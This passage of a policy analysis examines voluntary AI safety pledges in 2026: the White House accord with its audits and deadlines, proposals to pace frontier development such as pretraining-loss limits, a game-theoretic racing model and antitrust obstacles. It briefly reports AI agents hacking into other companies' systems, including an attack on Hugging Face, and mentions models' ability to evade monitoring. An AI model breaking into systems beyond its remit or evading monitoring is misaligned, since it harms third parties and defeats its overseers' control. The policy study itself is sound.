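| Signed July 2023, not in the Forum (Inflection) | 1 | 36.7% |
| Signed September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Signed July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |

Inflection signed on the first day but scored below the average for the September signatories. Seven of its eleven points were for steps that at least 14 of the 16 companies had taken, including the four for marking content. Inflection is only one case, but the early signatories' lead came entirely from the six large developers in the Forum. No later signatory belonged to the Forum, so the data cannot show how a frontier developer that signed late would have behaved.

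Wang and colleagues think that the first group's existing business practices probably matched the commitments better. The commitments were written for companies that train powerful models, and some later signatories largely did not train them. A company with few model weights of its own has little reason to build, or publish, an elaborate system for guarding them. More time to prepare is a weaker explanation, since both groups had more than 15 months before the researchers scored them. Apple had only about five months, which may explain part of its result.

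The Forum may have helped its members comply, since it publishes technical reports partly for that purpose. Its four founders averaged about 78 percent, while Amazon and Meta, which joined ten months later, each scored 66.7 percent. However, the founders also included the companies that had worked on safety testing longest, so the gap is at most weak evidence that the Forum helped. Organisers have reason to be careful about adding signatories. The September round more than doubled their number by adding companies to which parts of the text hardly applied, and these companies' low scores made the whole pledge look weaker.

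### Testing agreements with the government

Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government. Both had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and continued the testing.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and calls this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. Under these agreements, companies share early versions of their models so that the Center can assess the models' capabilities and security before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

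OpenAI and Anthropic had gone first, but the other three had not followed by the end of 2024. All three then appeared in a single announcement, when officials had become worried about what the newest models could do. That pattern fits a demand from outside better than gradual imitation. Developers also give up fairly little by signing a testing agreement. The government gets an early look at a model, but under a voluntary agreement the company still decides whether to release it.

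### The August framework

The same month, the White House shelved an executive order with firmer rules, which would have created some oversight of powerful new models but no licensing system. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reports that Musk, Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks persuaded the administration to shelve it, and that OpenAI had supported the order. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that on 2 June Trump signed an order asking officials to design a voluntary review of the most capable models before release.

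Officials presented the result on 4 August to a group that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. According to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026), the companies agreed to it, but the administration does not plan to publish it. The basic terms are uncertain. Nolan describes a review of up to 30 days before release, whereas SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reports that companies should give the government access at least 30 days before release.

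The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither condition was clearly defined. Companies submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and several officials, rather than one agency, review it in a high-security environment. The developer's employees would have limited access during the review. This restriction could reduce the danger from models that companies use internally before release, a danger that earlier proposals often overlooked.

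Smaller developers complained that a handful of dominant companies had heard the terms in private. Many of these developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and the framework appears to leave such models out. Avoiding a month of review may help these developers catch up, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. The exclusion also applies to the open-weight models that worry Washington most, which come from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

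One reason to keep parts of such a framework secret is that if the government published its tests of hacking ability, developers could train models to do well on them without making the models safer. The government could still publish the length of the review, the names of participating companies and the general criteria for including a model. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to regulating such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, feared by contrast that the framework would in effect be an arbitrary licensing system.

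Secrecy also makes the framework a poor way to spread a standard. Developers that were not at the meeting can't copy rules they haven't seen, and customers can't ask a supplier whether it follows them. Outsiders may still fear missing out on the government's favour, but meeting a higher safety standard would not obviously win it.

### The accord of 29 September 2026

By September the administration was under pressure to do more. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, and congressional elections were five weeks away. On 29 September Trump gave a lunch for technology executives, and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had adopted "super intelligence" as his term for AI in general, rather than for a future machine that far surpasses humans, and that day he also ordered federal agencies to use it.

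The accord consists of one page of text and one of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of controls that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
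- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. All the companies except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. They agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

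Large companies have long had their financial accounts checked in a similar way, with internal controls, internal and external auditors, and a board committee. But financial auditors work from detailed accounting rules that apply to every company. The accord has no such rules, so an auditor could confirm that a developer's controls work as intended even if they were designed to do very little. The outside audits of Responsible Care have the same weakness. Zuckerberg said the auditors would report to company boards, which does not give the public any way to compare the signatories.

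Still, the third layer is a real addition on paper. California and New York had both removed compulsory outside evaluation from their AI bills, but the heads of six companies, including some whose safety frameworks lacked several common elements, have now signed a pledge that includes it.

The accord had no penalties for companies that broke it and, when the companies signed it, no timetable. It also did not limit how fast they could develop or release models. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. He was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools.

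### Who drafted it and who did not sign

The idea reportedly came from Zuckerberg. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, first reported his role, and Politico confirmed it with five people familiar with the meeting. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Zuckerberg discussed the subject with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, when they sat together at a state dinner for China's president the week before. He then talked to Huang about principles for the next meeting with Trump and circulated a draft before the lunch. Huang helped gather support, and two of Politico's sources said he and administration officials also helped shape the text.

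Unlike the UNIX makers, the AI developers accepted a close rival's draft, and did so within days. The accord probably aroused little suspicion because it let each company write its own controls and choose its own auditor, so Meta gained little commercial advantage from drafting it. All six companies signed at the same time with the President watching, so refusing would have been awkward.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed the accord. The companies did not necessarily oppose its contents, since both had signed the 2023 commitments and published safety frameworks, and Microsoft had agreed to government testing in May. But the accord therefore lacked two major providers of the computing power on which other developers depend, and these providers could have made its terms a condition of service. Nvidia could in principle do something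 similar with its chips, but the accord does not include this.

### Deadlines for the signatories

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, lists Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among its members. Officials from this task force met the six signatories on 3 December and agreed on dates. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, took its place. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the list:

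| Date | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aimed to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

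The dates make the accord much easier to check, because nobody could say when a company had broken a promise with no date. By January, anyone can ask whether Meta has hired an auditor. The dates also put pressure on the slowest signatory, since one company without an auditor would stand out from five that had one.

But the deadlines mostly require only that something exist. A company can meet the second deadline by signing a contract, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The auditors will also start work up to a month before the companies have minimum standards to be audited against. The commitment on the board committee is weaker still, since the companies "will aim to" have it meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

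OpenAI and Anthropic had given outside evaluators access during the autumn, and OpenAI presented its programme as fulfilling the accord. The deadline is therefore a better test of Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The accord will have spread the practice that OpenAI and Anthropic started if these four companies choose auditors with technical expertise, give them access to unreleased models and let them publish. The companies could also meet the deadline with little change to how they work, by hiring firms that check only whether the right documents exist.

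### The case that a pledge prepares the way for law

A pledge can show legislators that a rule is practical and give them wording they can use. Its signatories may then support a law, because they already bear the cost of complying and would like their competitors to bear it too. The accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations, and Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Zuckerberg used the same phrase.

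Biden issued an executive order on AI three months after the first companies signed pledges in 2023. The order put mandatory requirements on some developers, although AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* notes that it applied mainly to the government. The pledges may have made the order easier to issue, but the administration was already planning to regulate. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The voluntary commitments remained in place, but nobody was enforcing them.

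The safety frameworks that companies promised at the Seoul summit are better evidence, since California later made such frameworks compulsory. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes OpenAI's June 2026 plan for "reverse federalism", in which a federal law would adopt what recent and pending state laws require. Two members of Congress, one from each party, drafted a federal bill at about the same time.

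### The case that a pledge replaces law

A pledge can also reduce the pressure to legislate. Politicians can point to it as proof that they have acted, and companies can argue that a law would interfere with something that already works.

Much of what the administration and its allies said in September supports this view. Trump said that companies should police themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu reads as a claim that the job was done. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the accord a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked over. Johnson,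 whose talk with Zuckerberg had led to the accord, said that technological progress had made a House task force's earlier legislative proposals obsolete.

The drafting history supports the same conclusion. In May, Zuckerberg and Musk helped stop an executive order that included some government oversight, and four months later they signed a pledge that included none. They may have changed their minds about safety over a summer of alarming incidents, in which one of Meta's models broke into another company's systems, but a company that wanted to avoid regulation would have done the same.

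Signing a pledge can be worthwhile for a company just because it makes a strict law less likely. Suppose such a law would cost each of eight companies $500 million a year and has a 40 percent chance of passing. Six of them sign a pledge that costs each $50 million a year, and the chance falls to 20 percent. Each signatory then spends $50 million a year to reduce its expected annual cost from the law by $100 million. The two companies that did not sign free ride on the pledge, since they get the same reduction without paying for it.

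The same figures also explain why signatories might later support a law. Once the six are spending $50 million each, a mild law requiring only what the pledge does would cost them nothing extra and would make the other two pay as well. The six would still oppose the strict law. A pledge may therefore help to bring in a law at the level companies first agreed to, but hinder anything more demanding.

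Critics of the accord think it sets far too low a standard. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The signatories could show that the accord is a start by supporting a bill that requires every frontier developer, including Microsoft and Amazon, to have an external auditor. Such a bill would require little more of them if they keep their promises, so opposition from a signatory would suggest that it had signed the accord to avoid legislation.

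## Proposals for AI developers to slow down together

The White House accord left its signatories free to develop AI as fast as they liked. Earlier that month, the heads of several of these companies had said that AI development should slow down, but their proposals depended mostly on rivals and governments acting too. A limit on development speed is the hardest safety standard to spread because AI developers compete largely on speed, so a company that ignores the limit gains an advantage over every company that follows it.

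### What each promise depended on

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI progress, in case AI systems began to design their successors faster than people could understand or control them. They did not ask any company to slow down. A policy expert who had talked to many signatories said they wanted the option of slowing down later, not a pause now.

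In September Amodei called for an actual slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the internet. His plan has three steps, which depend on others to different degrees:

- Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this whatever its competitors did.
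- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. This requires the other developers to take part, and governments to help where the law makes coordination difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, which requires some way to check that each side complies.

Only the first step was unconditional, and it lets outsiders see what a company is doing without slowing it down.

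*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), and Elon Musk also responded favourably. They may have agreed so quickly because doing so didn't oblige anyone to slow down first. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points out that the leading developers could in theory slow down at any time, but that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI said it would not sell shares to the public this year while it continued its safety work. Forgoing the sale this year is a real sacrifice, though it does not limit the company's research.

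Lawfare quotes a leading developer as saying it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if others at or near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". This conditional pledge can take effect only if the companies agree on which rivals count as at or near the frontier and how to check that they have slowed down.

By November, Amodei (2026) was proposing a law, described in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a managed pace for the most advanced models. He called a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* reports that in December he thought a temporary halt might be worth considering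 if other major countries joined, but doubted that an agreement could last.

The November essay also describes a way to put pressure on other companies without an agreement. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This could help spread the use of embedded evaluators. It seems less likely to spread a slowdown, because many researchers also want to work on the most powerful models.

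### Finding something to limit

Developers can't match one another's restraint unless they measure it in the same way. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, suggested using pretraining loss (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). This measures how badly a model predicts text during the first stage of its training, and a lower loss usually means a more capable model. Developers would commit not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a better way to follow a model's reasoning. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures, although they showed competitors where the company stood.

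Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss figures too, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), and said he was "responding in kind". This is clearer evidence of one company following another than the spread of safety frameworks is, although disclosing figures is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down.

凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out three drawbacks that Kaplan saw in using loss as a limit, along with his figures. The most obvious is that loss does not reflect improvements from reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped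 GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also objects that, under a limit, companies could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. They might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

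Comparing companies' models is also difficult, because models process text in pieces called tokens and each company divides text differently. Suppose two equally good models each make a total prediction error, or loss, of 700 units on the same document. If one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, their losses per token are 0.7 and 0.5, so the second looks more advanced. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit than OpenAI's, because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word. Anthropic would therefore have had a commercial reason to resist a crude version of OpenAI's proposal, even if Kaplan's objections were mistaken.

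In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think an outside organisation could solve the comparison problem by testing every company's models on the same text. They worry more about cheating. For example, a developer could train a very capable model never to use the letter Z, and its loss would be infinite because it could never predict a Z. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would have to read a company's training code and data to find subtler ones.

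Another problem is that developers could go on discovering better training methods that the limit kept them from using. If someone stole these methods, or a company broke the agreement, much of the time gained could be lost quickly. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit if a reasonable third party oversees it, because even a temporary delay gives safety researchers more time.

Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) similarly wants more attention to how much of the work AI does and whether people can monitor it. Tracking more measures makes cheating harder, but it also gives companies more to disagree about before any limit takes effect.

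Limiting the computing power used to train a single model would be simpler, but Kaplan's article suggests it would miss many models. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. A company could instead limit the share of its total computing power that it spends on making models more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition of such work in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let companies relabel capability research as something else.

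### Why each developer goes faster than the group would choose

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models a limit on the share of computing power that developers spend on capability research. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each spend half their computing power on capability research, 5 percent on safety research and the rest on serving customers. With this split, the modelled period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe.

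The danger comes partly from using powerful models, which adds risk every month, and partly from training stronger ones whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge accumulates over time and reduces both risks. Slower development means more months of exposure, but researchers know more by the time each stronger model arrives. With Gan's figures, the extra knowledge outweighs the extra exposure, so delay makes a catastrophe less likely.

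Suppose three AI developers, each worth 1, are competing for a commercial prize that adds 3 to the winner's value. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three stand to gain. If they avoid one and go at the same pace, each has a one-third chance of the prize and expects to end with 2. Arriving a month before the others raises a developer's chance from 33.3 to 35 percent, which adds 0.05 to the expected 2, a gain of 2.5 percent. Getting the reward a month sooner is worth another 0.25 percent, for a total gain of 2.75 percent.

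Each developer weighs this gain against the danger its speed creates. That danger threatens all three companies equally, but each developer considers only its own loss, a third of the total. It therefore keeps speeding up until the combined loss from saving another month is three times its own gain, or about 8.3 percent.

If all three companies arrive a month earlier, nobody's chance of winning the prize improves, and as a group they gain only the 0.25 percent from getting their rewards sooner. Deciding together, they would therefore stop speeding up once saving another month added more than 0.25 percent to the danger, whereas each company acting alone tolerates 33 times as much.

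| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% each | 75% |
| One slows to the group's best pace | 0.06% for that developer, 35% for each rival | 57% |
| A rule binds all three but may delay them by at most 12 months | 7.7% each | 47% |
| A rule binds all three to the group's best pace | 0.06% each | 6% |

The group's best pace is close to a halt, and lengthens the period from 18 months to 69. This pace maximises the companies' combined profits, which don't include what customers lose by waiting or the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. The rule with a 12-month maximum is probably a better guide to what governments or companies might accept, but it leaves a much higher risk.

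One developer's restraint achieves only about 27 percent of what the full rule would. Its rivals slow down somewhat because, with one competitor far behind, they have better odds and gain less from further speed. But they still spend 35 percent of their computing power on capability research. A voluntary promise by all three to keep to the pace that is best for the group would not last, since each would gain by speeding up again. Gan doesn't calculate the effect of two of the three slowing down, which an organiser building a coalition would particularly want to know.

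In the model, the race would also end if every developer immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable. Nobody could then get ahead, and all would slow to the group's best pace. But real companies would withhold some findings or publish them late, and foreign rivals could use whatever they did publish.

### What audits alone achieve

In Gan's model, the audits that the White House accord requires do not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much by arriving early.

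Audits can still reduce the danger. If they led every developer to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. But the developers would also use all their remaining computing power for capability research, leaving none for customers. With the same share for safety and a rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 percent.

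Something similar happens if audits make safety research more productive. With a 25 percent improvement, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63 percent if developers kept their old pace. But because speed is now less dangerous, they increase the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent.

Gan does not model how well auditors do their work. A speed limit would also need auditors to check it, as Amodei argued when he made embedded evaluators his first step. Gan's result therefore supports adding a speed limit to the accord, but does not show that the audits are useless.

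### How far to trust the numbers

Gan says his inputs are scenario assumptions, not estimates of the actual danger. The 75 percent risk, the 18 months and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published Larsen and colleagues' analysis. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then adjusted the benefit of arriving early until the model produced that figure. The model therefore can't prove that real developers hurry because they are competing for a prize.

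He repeated the calculation with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed:

| Result | 75% baseline | 25% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe under a rule binding all three | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Research share under that rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Danger a racing developer accepts to save a month | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| The same figure as a multiple of what the group accepts | 33 | 6.9 |

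The rule still lowers risk, but by 21 percentage points instead of 69. On average, the prize accounts for 44 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the rule, compared with 65 percent in the baseline, so each developer's disregard for its rivals' losses matters more.

Surveys that Gan cites put AI researchers' typical estimate of the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent. He argues that the model needs a higher figure than general forecasts because it assumes that a rapid takeoff happens. Below about 11.8 percent, the model cannot reproduce its assumed pace, because developers would go faster than that even without a prize. They want their rewards sooner and ignore the danger to others.

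The model's most important assumption for policy is that time makes AI safer. If safety researchers learned nothing during a delay, neither the group nor any single developer in the model would have a reason to slow down. In his September essay, Amodei says he thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to study the dangers that concern him, whereas current models give them plenty to study. This is a plausible reason to expect a delay to help, but only if companies spend the time on safety research, which a speed limit alone does not require.

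### When cooperation may break antitrust law

In Gan's model, adding competitors speeds up the race. With two developers, each would use 11 percent of its computing power for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 53 percent. With four, those figures would rise to 95 percent and 81 percent. Antitrust law generally favours more competition and treats rivals' agreements to limit it as suspect.

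*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains how this affects AI developers in the United States. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or divide up a market. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

Courts would ordinarily judge joint safety tests, accident reports and shared technical standards under antitrust law's rule of reason, and most would probably be lawful if companies did not use them to exchange sensitive commercial information. Legal uncertainty can still deter companies. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released, perhaps because they feared that sharing unreleased ones would bring more scrutiny.

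A joint pause or speed limit is riskier because it can look like an agreement to restrict output, which is a classic antitrust violation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects many joint research projects by requiring courts to judge them under the rule of reason and by limiting damages to the actual harm instead of triple that amount. But it excludes agreements that restrict output. If a court found that a slowdown had cost ten million subscribers $2 a month each for a year, the companies could owe $720 million instead of $240 million.

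A company that decides alone to slow down avoids this problem, because a violation requires an agreement. It can be hard to tell whether a commitment involves an agreement. OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and assist it. Felstead thinks the promise to stop competing might count as OpenAI's own decision, but that assisting a rival would presumably need the rival's consent. Kaplan describes Pachocki's common limits as something developers could adopt "individually", which would be legally safer than negotiating them together.

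### The subscribers' lawsuit

Public statements supporting a slowdown were enough to prompt a lawsuit. On 18 September, six days after the company heads made the statements, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Musk's SpaceX. They claimed that the companies had coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

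*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements. Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Together, the remarks could suggest that the companies knew of a legal problem and planned to go ahead anyway. But Altman was talking about safety work, much of which needs no agreement on pace, and executives can support the same policy without agreeing to carry it out.

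### A waiver or clearer guidance

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that developers could hold safety talks. Constantin notes that there is nobody in Europe to ask for an equivalent waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the developers' request for an exemption a ruse and proposes structured safety talks instead.

Anthropic, the company asking for the waiver, also had the most to protect. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that the race is dangerous but objects to letting Amodei set its pace, because Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell shares. If every developer slows down equally, the leader stays ahead. That is a good reason for someone other than the leading companies to choose the limit, though it doesn't make a slowdown wrong.

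Regulators could instead issue guidance on which kinds of cooperation are lawful, and Felstead describes two ways to provide it. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, and add explicit protection for AI safety research. Developers could also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan before they carry it out.

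Guidance would help most with joint testing and accident reports, where uncertainty is the main obstacle. It would do less for a speed limit, because regulators cannot rewrite the Sherman Act and their approval does not stop customers from suing. Felstead suggests that Congress could amend the research act to allow temporary, reviewable restrictions on output that respond to specific dangers, such as a newly discovered capability. Congress could also set the speed limit itself, so that companies would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement with their competitors.

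### Developers outside the agreement

A law could also bind American developers that refused to join voluntarily. Nolan reports that experts attribute the July statement to companies wanting neutral rules that apply to all of them at once, and someone to verify that everyone has slowed down.

Foreign developers are harder to reach. Trump's adviser David Sacks argued in August that a regulator for AI would handicap the United States because China would not accept the same constraints, according to Fortune (2026). The objection applies even more to a voluntary speed limit. Developers outside the agreement could win customers while members held back, as in the version of the ten-developer example where the rest stayed out however many joined.

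One reply is that members can give up some of their lead and still stay ahead. Suppose they are nine months ahead of a foreign rival and slow to two-thirds of their former pace. The rival gains one month on them every three months, so they stay ahead for 27 months. If restrictions on chip exports also slow the rival to five-sixths of its former pace, they stay ahead for 54 months. Amodei favours such restrictions, along with limits on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Both would give members more time to work on safety while they are still ahead.

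These figures assume that the rival neither steals nor copies what the members know. Larsen and colleagues' concern about unused progress applies here, because a thief could use methods the members had agreed not to use. A speed limit would therefore need strong protection against theft, and Anthropic has said that no company can provide that protection against governments on its own.

The other reply is to include China. Nolan mentions some experts who suggest an agreement like those on nuclear weapons, with limits on both sides and ways to verify them. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Reporting an accident is a much smaller concession than slowing research, so progress on a hotline is little evidence of whether China would agree to limit how fast it develops AI. But Chinese developers would also suffer in a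 global catastrophe, which gives them some reason to slow down if others do. Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, so it cannot show whether that reason would outweigh the chance to take the lead.
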